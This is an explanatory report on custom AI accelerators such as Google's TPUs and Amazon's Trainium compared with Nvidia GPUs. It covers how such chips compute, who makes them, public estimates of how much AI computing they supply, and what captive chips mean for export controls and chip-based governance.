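# Custom AI accelerators in cloud data centres and what they mean for hardware-based governance

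## Background: GPUs, custom accelerators and oversight through hardware

Cloud companies run AI on two kinds of chip. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell on the open market, are programmable processors that do many calculations at once. Custom accelerators are designed only for AI calculations, usually by one company for its own use. Google has the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, and Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have since developed their own. The industry also calls these chips ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) or XPUs. A few years ago, most hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run very large data centres, did nearly all their AI work on Nvidia GPUs. They now also install their own chips, but still order millions of GPUs.

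The change matters to governments because controlling chips has become one of their main ways to regulate AI. The United States restricts which AI chips companies may export, and researchers have proposed building checks into the chips. Both efforts developed around Nvidia's products.

### What an AI chip computes

For hardware purposes, a neural network is a stack of large tables of numbers, called weights. To run the network, a computer turns the input (a sentence, say) into lists of numbers, multiplies each list by a table of weights, applies a simple function to the result and passes it to the next table. Each output number is a sum of products, y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, where W is the table and x the incoming list. Multiplying one list by a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns therefore takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. A large language model repeats this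 through dozens of layers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of multipliers can do thousands of them at once.

Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on some data, measures the error in the output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Inference means using the finished network to answer a question or write code. It is a recurring expense, since every query uses computing power long after training has ended (Kumari, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia*). In a language model, inference has two stages. In "prefill" the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and in "decode" it produces the answer one token at a time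 (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra*).

Makers advertise a chip's speed in operations per second. A teraflop is a trillion of them, a petaflop a thousand trillion and an exaflop a million trillion. The figure is hard to interpret without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (FP16) is more exact than on 8-bit (FP8) or 4-bit (FP4) numbers, but shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, and neural networks tolerate considerable rounding. The same chip can have a different speed at each precision. For example, Meta's MTIA 400 reaches 6 petaflops in an 8-bit format and 18 in a 4-bit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

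Comparisons between chip generations often mix 4-bit and 8-bit operations. Google says a pod of its TPU 8t chips (a group that a fast network joins into one machine) has nearly three times the computing performance of a pod of the previous generation, Ironwood, based on figures of 121 and 42.5 exaflops. But the first figure counts 4-bit operations, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, and the second counts 8-bit operations, according to Tom's Hardware. Multiplying each speed by its bit length reduces the gain to about 1.4 times. US export rules use this product, called total processing performance (TPP), to determine which chips they cover.

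Memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. During decode the chip must fetch the model's weights again for each new token, and the multipliers sit idle until the weights arrive. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips beside the processor with very wide connections to it. Amazon's Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of HBM and can read 4.9 terabytes from it each second. If a model's weights filled that memory, the chip could read them through about 34 times a second, so one user could get at most 34 tokens a second from it, however fast the arithmetic. Real systems exceed this limit by splitting the weights over many chips and by using model designs that read only part of the weights for each token. Even so, Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) ranks HBM bandwidth as the most important factor in how fast a chip runs generative AI.

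Memory on the processor itself (SRAM) is faster still, though it takes up far more chip area. Amazon's Trainium3SR, introduced on 1 December 2026, uses SRAM and no HBM. Amazon reports that its language model Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 when Trainium3 handles prefill and Trainium3SR handles decode.

### How a custom accelerator differs from a GPU

Nvidia first built GPUs to draw images, a task in which millions of pixels need the same calculation. Programmers found that the same parallel hardware suited other work, and Nvidia's CUDA software made it convenient to use. A GPU can now train and run AI models, simulate the weather, or test a neural network design invented after the chip was made. Designers of custom accelerators give up some of that flexibility to reduce cost and power use on a known workload.

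Most of a TPU's arithmetic happens in a "systolic array", a grid of small multipliers. In the classic design, each cell holds one weight, multiplies each incoming number by it, adds the product to a running total and passes the total to a neighbouring cell. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the chip reads data once and passes it through thousands of arithmetic units without going back to memory for each step. Each of Ironwood's arrays is 256 cells by 256, or 65,536 multipliers.

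The first TPU, which entered service in 2015, was a card that plugged into an existing server. Google's engineers called it a coprocessor because it could not run a program by itself and needed the server's main processor to send it instructions. It did only inference. Google later designed TPUs that also train models, but a TPU still works alongside a host processor, which for the eighth generation is Google's own Axion chip.

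GPUs and custom accelerators overlap more than their names suggest. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have contained dedicated matrix units for years, and custom accelerators remain programmable. Each processing element of Meta's MTIA 300, for example, pairs a matrix engine with two small general-purpose vector cores. Meta argues that makers typically design GPUs for the heaviest job, training very large models, which makes inference on them more expensive than it could be. Meta designs inference chips and so has an interest in that argument, but Google's chips do show the trade-off. According to heise online, Google's 8t training chip reaches 12.6 petaflops at 4 bits, against 10.1 for its 8i inference chip, while the 8i has more memory (288 gigabytes against 216) and reads it about a third faster.

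### The main custom accelerators in late 2026

The table gives the owner's stated purpose for each chip. "Co-designer" means an outside company that turns the owner's architecture into a design a factory can make.

| Chip | Owner | Co-designer | Intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU Trillium (6th generation) | Google | Broadcom | Training and inference | Generally available |
| TPU Ironwood (7th generation) | Google | Broadcom, MediaTek | Large-scale training and inference | Generally available |
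| TPU 8t | Google | Google names none | Training of the largest models | "Coming soon" |
| TPU 8i | Google | Google names none | Inference and later-stage training | "Coming soon" |
| TPU 8tx | Google | Google names none | Confidential inference, small-scale training | "Coming soon" |
| TPU 8i Max | Google | Google names none | Work with very long inputs | "Coming soon" |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | Marvell (for the Trainium line) | Training and inference | Generally available since December 2025 |
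| Trainium3SR | Amazon | Amazon names none | Decode stage of inference | Limited preview |
| Trainium4 | Amazon | Marvell (for the Trainium line) | Training and inference | Announced; first systems due in the second half of 2027 |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | Marvell (for the Maia line) | Inference | In production |
| Maia 300 | Microsoft | Marvell (for the Maia line) | Inference | Announced; large-scale deployment planned for 2027 |
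| MTIA 300 | Meta | Broadcom | Training of ranking and recommendation models | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Meta | Broadcom | Generative AI, ranking and recommendation | Past laboratory tests by March 2026, deployment to follow |
| MTIA 450 and 500 | Meta | Broadcom | Inference for generative AI | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom | Inference | First systems due by the end of 2026 |

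The co-designer column is the least certain. Meta and OpenAI have themselves named Broadcom as their co-designer. For Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the names come from Tom's Hardware, which links Marvell to Trainium and Maia without saying which generations Marvell worked on. Google has not said who helped with its eighth generation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) reported, however, that Google had extended its chip collaboration with Broadcom to 2031.

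The announcement of a custom chip is weak evidence that anyone has stopped using GPUs for any task, because release dates slip, makers' web pages contain errors, and some chips are little used once they reach data centres. In April 2026 Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, promised in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the 8t and 8i would be generally available within the year, but Google Cloud's product page still listed both as "coming soon" in November. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists Trainium3 on its chip page at 2.52 teraflops, a thousand times too low; Tom's Hardware gives 2.517 petaflops. Microsoft's first chip, Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, according to Tom's Hardware, and the carmaker Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training chip after years of work.

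A chip's intended use is also a poor guide to what it can do. Vahdat notes that the 8t and the 8i can each run various workloads, and Meta expects that its inference-first MTIA 450 and 500 could also train generative models. Jalapeño is the most specialised of these chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not design it to train new models and so remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others.

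### From architecture to data centre

Jalapeño is a useful example of the supply chain because its makers have disclosed who does what. OpenAI designed the architecture, deciding how much arithmetic, memory and networking the chip should have for the models it expects to run. Google does this work for the TPU, and Annapurna Labs, a chip design company that Amazon bought in 2015, does it for Trainium.

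The next step is physical design, in which engineers turn the architecture into an exact layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them and check that it will run at the intended speed. They then send the finished files to the factory, a step called tape-out. Broadcom did the silicon implementation for Jalapeño, and OpenAI (2026) put the time from first design to tape-out at nine months. Broadcom and Marvell dominate this work, so a few engineering firms do the physical design for chips that carry many different names.

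A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, then prints the layout onto silicon wafers. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. TSMC also makes Nvidia's GPUs and the custom chips for Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

The finished processor still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from three main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging mounts the memory stacks and the processor side by side on a shared base that carries the dense wiring between them. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, and Tom's Hardware judged in May 2026 that TSMC's CoWoS capacity limited output more than its wafer capacity did. GPUs and custom accelerators compete for the same packaging lines.

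After packaging, another company fits the chips onto boards and into racks with power, cooling and network links. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, does this for Jalapeño, and OpenAI expects Microsoft and other partners to house the systems in their data centres. Amazon is designing Trainium4 to work with Nvidia's NVLink Fusion, a chip-to-chip connection, so that the same rack infrastructure can take both Trainium and GPU servers.

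GPUs and custom accelerators follow nearly the same route until the last stage. Nvidia then sells its chips to server makers, resellers and many cloud companies, and each sale leaves an invoice and often an export record. A captive chip, which its designer uses only in its own data centres, goes from the factory to those data centres. Customers may rent time on it but never take delivery.

### Two forms of oversight through hardware

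Hardware-based governance is oversight of AI through the chips it runs on. Software is easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few factories can make, and training the most capable models takes thousands of them. A government that knows where the chips are, or can influence how they work, has some control over who can build such models.

The older form is tracking who makes, buys and holds chips, and where. Export controls depend on it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licences to export chips above set performance levels and keeps a blacklist of buyers, the Entity List. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported that neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way to know who held a chip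 once it had left the country. A smuggler could set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators might need years to get that company onto the Entity List. CNAS argued that this lack of information also makes the controls blunt, because officials who cannot tell one end user from another restrict them all.

The other form puts a mechanism into the chip, its firmware or the module around it. CNAS's main examples are location verification, which uses signals to and from known servers to check where a chip is; a limit on fast communication between chips, to prevent their use in large training clusters; and licences that expire, after which the chip slows or stops. The two forms overlap, since location verification is a mechanism for tracking. Related features are common in other products, such as the one Apple uses to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone.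 An earlier example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a back door for officials, which CNAS treats as the model to avoid. CNAS also warned that commercial mechanisms generally do not protect against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a chip smuggler would have.

Work on both forms has mostly assumed a chip that Nvidia, or a company like it, has sold to somebody else. CNAS recommended that the government support research by Nvidia, Intel and AMD, and that it exempt exported chips from new restrictions if they carried approved features. Nvidia's dominance of the market is the obvious reason for this focus, but researchers were also trying to stop chips from reaching China through resellers, and a chip that never leaves Google's buildings does not pose that risk. Relief from export restrictions is also a strong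 incentive for a company that earns its money by shipping chips abroad, but a weak one for a company that keeps its chips. Finally, a mechanism that limits use works most naturally when the company that writes the firmware is not the company whose use is limited, and with a captive chip they are the same company.

Custom accelerators may still have the technical basis for this kind of oversight. CNAS itself cites Google, which already verifies remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. However, Google does this for its own security and the results go to Google, so an outside regulator would need some reason to trust them.

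The assumption that custom accelerators stay in their developers' own data centres is also weakening. Google now sells complete TPU systems to selected customers for use in data centres other than its own, and its parent Alphabet booked the first revenue from those contracts in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium systems in late 2027. A TPU sold this way can be resold or shipped elsewhere like any GPU.

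## Counts of chips: how much computing has moved to custom accelerators

At the end of 2025, custom accelerators supplied roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, almost all of it from Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. No company or government publishes a worldwide total. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI chips, models and data centres. Epoch relies mostly on company accounts, along with analysts' reports and satellite data, and some of its estimates have turned out to be very inaccurate.

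Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. The H100 is the Nvidia GPU that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024. On this scale, Amazon's Trainium2 is worth 0.67 of an H100, Google's Ironwood 2.3, and Nvidia's B200 about 2.5. The B200 and the later B300 belong to Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100. Epoch does not count the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it says are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

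### Who owns the computing power

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch estimated that five US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of global AI computing power. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. TPUs made up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Amazon had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to a little under 1 million H100s. TPUs and Trainium2 together come to nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total.

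That one-quarter share is very unevenly spread. About four-fifths of Google's computing power came from chips it designed itself, while Nvidia chips made up most of what the other four hyperscalers, including Amazon, had acquired. Google was therefore the only hyperscaler that had moved most of its AI computing off GPUs by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI infers its ownership figures in several steps. Nvidia reports to investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from large cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch divides that share among individual companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For custom accelerators, it assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. This was reasonable for 2025, but it will overstate Google's holdings in 2026 unless Epoch changes it, because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,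 has begun buying TPUs for itself.

The stock is also growing so fast that any figure is out of date within months. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that Epoch's January 2026 total was just over 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing more than 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch's Nvidia data then stopped in October 2025, which explains at least part of the gap between 15 and 20 million. Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which works out at roughly 25% a quarter.

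TPU shipments have recently grown much faster. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom, Google's main co-designer, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, equal to about half of all the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. If other chips grew at their usual rate that quarter, custom accelerators' share rose and is probably now above the 25% figure for 2025.

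The 800,000 figure counts only TPUs that Broadcom shipped, so it excludes any that Google obtained through another co-designer. Epoch tries to count deliveries for every maker, but shipped chips take time to reach a working data centre, so its figures somewhat exceed the computing power in use.

### Chips, peak speed and inference capacity

A count of chips alone can mislead because chips differ widely in computing power. According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Google took delivery of about 1.45 million units of one small TPU, the v5e, in 2024. That was more than half the number of chips Nvidia sold that year in its flagship line, about 2.67 million H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory). But each v5e has only 0.2 times the computing power of an H100, so Google's v5es were equivalent to about 290,000 H100s, or 11% of Nvidia's sales in that line.

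The word "chip" is itself ambiguous. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, and Epoch reads the figure as 3 million GPUs. Google's planned ninth-generation TPU will have four such pieces, according to TechSpot, so comparisons with it will be ambiguous in the same way.

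Counting in H100-equivalents partly corrects for differences in performance between chips. The average TPU in Broadcom's third-quarter shipments was equivalent to 2.5 H100s, up from about 2.1 the quarter before, matching a B200 in peak 8-bit speed. But peak speed does not account for memory, which often limits inference speed. Epoch introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to address this.

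The index is an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps. An agent builds up a long history of instructions, files and earlier results. The chip caches its intermediate results for that history so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text at every step. In Epoch's standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). Each user's cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read from it for every token it writes. The index therefore depends on memory size and bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic, as well as raw computing speed.

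On this measure Nvidia looks far stronger. In mid-2026 Blackwell chips made up about 50% of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold so far, but 73% of the modelled capacity for agentic inference. Per unit of peak computing power, they therefore provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as the average of all other chips. Ironwood, Google's newest TPU in large-scale use at the time, accounted for about 14% of inference capacity. Older GPUs, older TPUs, Trainium, and AMD and Huawei chips made up the remaining 13% or so.

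Much of Blackwell's advantage is over older Nvidia chips. Epoch calculates that a GB300 (a B300 installed in a system with Nvidia's own processors) has eight times the inference capacity of an H200, although a B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast in peak 8-bit speed. Growth also looks faster on the index. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. Epoch expects slower growth from here, since it estimates that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, will have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300 per GPU.

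The index describes what hardware could do, and real systems fall short of it. It ignores how mature a chip's software is and how efficiently a given model runs. Epoch checked the index against an actual model, Kimi K3, and found that a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Other chips may fall short by as much or more, so the ranking need not change. In the extreme case where only Blackwell chips ran at half their modelled rate and all other chips reached theirs, Blackwell's share would drop from 73% to about 57%, still above its share of peak speed.

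The choice of workload matters at least as much. Short questions with little history would make less use of Blackwell's memory, and training a model is a different job. So the 73% figure applies to one important kind of work in 2026, while the 50% figure is more useful to a government that wants to know who could do a large amount of AI computing of some kind. Neither figure shows custom accelerators ahead of Nvidia.

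### Counting TPUs from Broadcom's accounts

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has. Outsiders can estimate the number because Google designs the architecture but buys the finished chips from Broadcom, a listed company that has to report its revenue. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate the number of chips, and its 2025 figures show how the method works and how much it depends on guesses.

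Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year was almost exactly $20 billion, including networking chips, which carry data between processors. Broadcom told investors that custom accelerators were 65% of its AI chip revenue in the third quarter. If that share held for the whole year, accelerators brought in $13 billion.

Epoch could calculate Google's share of 2024 revenue by subtraction, because the other large customer, Meta, had disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom. For 2025 it relied on estimates that Google accounted for roughly 90% of the accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion of the $13 billion. Two rough checks support this figure. Google's capital spending rose about 75% between 2024 and 2025, and increasing its 2024 TPU spending by the same percentage gives $12 billion to $13 billion. Outside analysts put the figure between $11 billion and $13 billion.

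The third step is to estimate the price of a chip, which neither company publishes. Epoch adds up the estimated costs of the processor silicon, the high-bandwidth memory, the advanced packaging and the module's other parts. The total for Ironwood is $4,600 to $5,500. Epoch then assumes that Broadcom keeps a gross margin of about 60%, meaning that 60% of the price is left after the cost of making the chip. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would then sell for $5,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $12,500. The price would be $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch's median price for Ironwood is $12,000, and The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the same figure. One semiconductor research firm had put the price at $8,000, which would mean that the same spending bought 50% more chips.

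The last step causes the most trouble because Google buys several generations of TPU in the same year at very different prices, so the number of chips depends on the mix. The table divides the whole $12 billion by Epoch's median price for each generation in turn.

| If the whole $12 billion had bought | Median price | Number of chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
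| TPU v5p (2023, for training) | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.7 million |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

The same money buys between 1 million and 2.9 million chips, depending on the mix of generations. The total in H100-equivalents differs much less between Trillium and Ironwood, because Ironwood costs about three times as much and is two and a half times as fast. The total is much lower if an older generation makes up a large part of the mix, since the v5p delivers less than half as much speed per dollar.

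Epoch AI relied heavily on conversations with industry experts to estimate the mix of TPU generations. The experts said that Google's suppliers tend to switch from one generation to the next quickly, with little overlap, whereas Nvidia phases its generations in over several quarters. Epoch's estimates for 1 January to 2 November 2025 sum to about 2.35 million TPUs, or about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, and 87% of the chips were Trillium. Epoch runs the calculation many times with different values for each uncertain input to get a range, which is widest for a generation that has only just entered production. For Ironwood in the third quarter of 2025, the estimate was 51,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 24,000 to 78,000.

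The method has become harder to apply to Google since then. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion between May and July 2026, 73% of it from accelerators, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*. That is about $12 billion of accelerators in one quarter, as much as Google spent in all of 2025 by Epoch's estimate. Broadcom now has six accelerator customers, and Anthropic has overtaken Google as the largest. During the quarter, Broadcom shipped Ironwood chips in volume to both companies, started mass shipments of the newer TPU 8i to Google, and began shipping OpenAI's Jalapeño.

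An outsider can no longer assume that nine-tenths of the accelerator revenue is Google's. Even a good estimate of the total number of TPUs would not show how many belong to Google and how many to Anthropic. To work out who can train the largest models, a regulator needs to know who holds the chips as well as how many exist. A government could ask Google or Broadcom directly, but anyone relying on public accounts has to work with a single revenue figure that now covers six customers and several chip designs.

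### What Amazon's and Nvidia's own figures revealed

Amazon's published count of its Trainium2 chips allowed a rare check on outside estimates. In early January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had received about 2.5 million of the chips over 2024 and 2025, and noted in its dataset that it was "relatively confident" the total was over 2 million. On 5 February Amazon told investors that it had "landed" 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

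Epoch AI has since explained that its estimate relied mainly on evidence from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Using satellite data and Amazon's statements, Epoch estimated that by late December the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips and the one at Madison, Mississippi, about 320,000, a little over a million together. To get a world total, it also estimated that these two sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips.

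Dividing by two uncertain shares magnifies the uncertainty. A million chips at Rainier implies about 1.35 million in total if both shares are at the top of their ranges, and almost 2.5 million if both are at the bottom. Epoch later published a version of this model with a central estimate of 1.9 million and an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's number falls inside the interval, near its lower end. Epoch could see the buildings reasonably well in satellite images, so the weak point was probably the missing information about customers, which Amazon held.

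Amazon's disclosure is imprecise, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure dates from February, not the end of the year. It was still better than any outside estimate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley had forecast about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips from TSMC during 2025, which fits Amazon's figure well. But before February 2026, nobody outside the company had a good reason to trust that forecast over the higher ones.

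There is even less public evidence on Amazon's other chips. Figures from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, suggest that Amazon made about 200,000 first-generation Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024 (Inferentia is Amazon's older inference line), while estimates from Omdia, another research firm, suggest about a million. Epoch points out that these chips are so weak that the difference has little effect on total computing power. As of February 2026, Epoch's model left out Trainium3 for lack of evidence. The Broadcom method does not work for Amazon because Amazon's design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

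Nvidia's chips are much easier to count than custom accelerators. The company reports data-centre computing revenue every quarter and gives investors a fair idea of which chip generations it came from. According to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100 generation for $100 billion and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch's revenue-based model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, errors of about 8% and 15%, compared with 79% for Trainium2.

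Chip totals disclosed by manufacturers also help researchers catch mistakes in their estimates. Epoch AI found a bug in its Nvidia model that made GPU prices higher than intended, and therefore the unit count too low. Fixing the bug pushed the count of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had announced. Epoch took this to mean that its price assumptions were too low, raised them slightly, and ended up with almost the same total as before. A similar bug in the TPU model could go unnoticed for years because Google has published no total to check the estimate against.

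Outsiders can therefore count Nvidia's GPUs to within about 15%, but they had no count of Trainium2 chips until Amazon disclosed one in a single sentence, and they still have only an estimate for TPUs. The difference comes more from business models than from secrecy. Nvidia sells its chips, so they appear in its revenue and investors demand detail about them. Amazon and Google use most of their chips themselves or rent them out through their clouds, so the chips appear in their accounts as capital spending, mixed in with buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. As computing power moves to custom accelerators, the accounts that researchers have used to measure the world's stock cover a smaller share of it.

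### Forecasts of TPU output

Analysts' forecasts for the next few years differ even more than the estimates of past sales. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that forecasts for TPU production in 2026 jumped from about 2 million units to about 4 million, and gives forecasts of 5 million for 2027 and 7 million for 2028. In November 2026 the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected 8 to 9 million in 2027, 14 to 15 million in 2028 and 16 to 18 million in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. His figure for 2028 is about twice Peddie's.

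The figure of 4 million for 2026 now looks too high, at least for TPUs that come through Broadcom. Somala and You's estimates imply that Broadcom shipped about 485,000 in the second quarter and 800,000 in the third. Unless it shipped more in the first quarter than in the second, it would have to ship more than 2.2 million in the fourth to reach 4 million, nearly three times its third-quarter total. TPUs from another co-designer could make up part of the difference, and some chips made in 2026 may ship later.

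Kuo estimates that OpenAI will seek about 12 million TPUs and Anthropic about 14 million across 2028 and 2029. Together they would take 26 million of the 30 to 33 million TPUs he expects in those two years, leaving Google with 4 to 7 million for its own services and all its other cloud customers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the company's first priority was its own AI development. Either output will be higher than Kuo expects or OpenAI and Anthropic will not get all the TPUs they want.

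The forecast that most directly compares Google with Nvidia comes from Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group, and TechSpot categorised it as a rumour. Fubon estimated that Nvidia would supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026 and 12.4 million in 2028, while Google would deploy 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028. That would put the two companies level in number of chips, but not necessarily in computing power, as the v5e illustrates.

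### Whether custom chips are replacing GPUs

The evidence suggests that custom chips are not replacing GPUs in the sense that cloud companies buy fewer of them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026 was 75% higher than a year earlier. The five hyperscalers still accounted for slightly over half of it, although Nvidia said that other customers had led the growth.

Epoch AI estimates that Google and Amazon, the two companies with the largest custom chip programmes, each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, up from about 8% in 2024. These shares are uncertain. Epoch partly adjusted them to fit Nvidia's statements about hyperscalers as a group, and it acknowledges that Google and Amazon may have cut back relative to the others. But it considers a fall to 5% or less unlikely because The Information reported very large orders from both. It reported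 that Google had ordered 400,000 Blackwell GPUs by August 2024, at a cost of about $15 billion, and in January 2025 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks.

At 9%, Google would have spent about $18 billion with Nvidia in 2025, compared with about $12 billion on TPUs. The Nvidia figure includes networking equipment and often whole servers, while the TPU figure covers only chip modules. Google almost certainly got more computing power from its TPUs than from its Nvidia purchases. Even so, Google, which has gone further with its own chips than any other hyperscaler, may well have paid Nvidia more than it paid Broadcom.

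Google has reasons to keep buying Nvidia GPUs whether or not its own TPUs are better. Nvidia GPUs are the most popular choice among companies that rent AI chips, and Google could lose cloud customers to rivals if it offered only TPUs. One industry analyst has also claimed that Google cannot get enough TPUs and has to fill the gap with GPUs. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that Google runs its models for users on both, according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*.

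Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs. Even if each were only as fast as a B200, together they would add about 5 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Google's entire holdings at the end of 2025. That is more than five times the computing power of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon had received by February 2026. Trainium3 and its successors will narrow that gap, but it is unclear by how much because Amazon has not said how many of those chips it has.

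Custom accelerators are replacing GPUs more in share than in absolute numbers. In Google's own data centres, TPUs already do most of the work that GPUs might otherwise do. Worldwide, custom accelerators are taking a growing share of the chip market, but GPU sales are growing too. A government that tracks chips will therefore have more to count, because it must still follow GPUs as well as the new chips, which are harder to see.

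## Measurements of cost and power: why cloud companies design their own chips

Cloud companies design their own chips mainly to pay less for computing. Epoch AI estimates that a custom accelerator and an Nvidia GPU of equal peak speed cost about the same to make, so most of the saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. A custom accelerator can also do more work per watt, which matters most to companies whose data centres are short of power. In the first outside tests of Google's Ironwood TPU, the cost advantage was smaller than chip prices suggest, and it disappeared in some settings.

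### Why a specialised chip can do more per watt

A chip uses electricity to do arithmetic, to move numbers in and out of memory, and to decide which operation comes next. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Google's account of its first TPU, that reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic. They therefore saved energy mostly on everything other than arithmetic.

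The systolic array does this by reusing each number it reads. Suppose a chip has to multiply the inputs 5 and 6 by a table of weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The answers are 1×5 + 2×6 = 17 and 3×5 + 4×6 = 39. The chip first loads the weights into a grid of four cells, with 1 above 2 in the left column and 3 above 4 in the right column. The inputs then move from left to right across the grid, and running totals move down.

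1. The input 5 enters the top row. The top-left cell multiplies it by 1, passes the total of 5 down and passes the input on to the right.
2. The input 6 enters the bottom row. The bottom-left cell multiplies it by 2, adds the 5 from above and sends out 17. At the same moment the top-right cell multiplies 5 by 3 and passes 15 down.
3. The bottom-right cell multiplies 6 by 4, adds the 15 and sends out 39.

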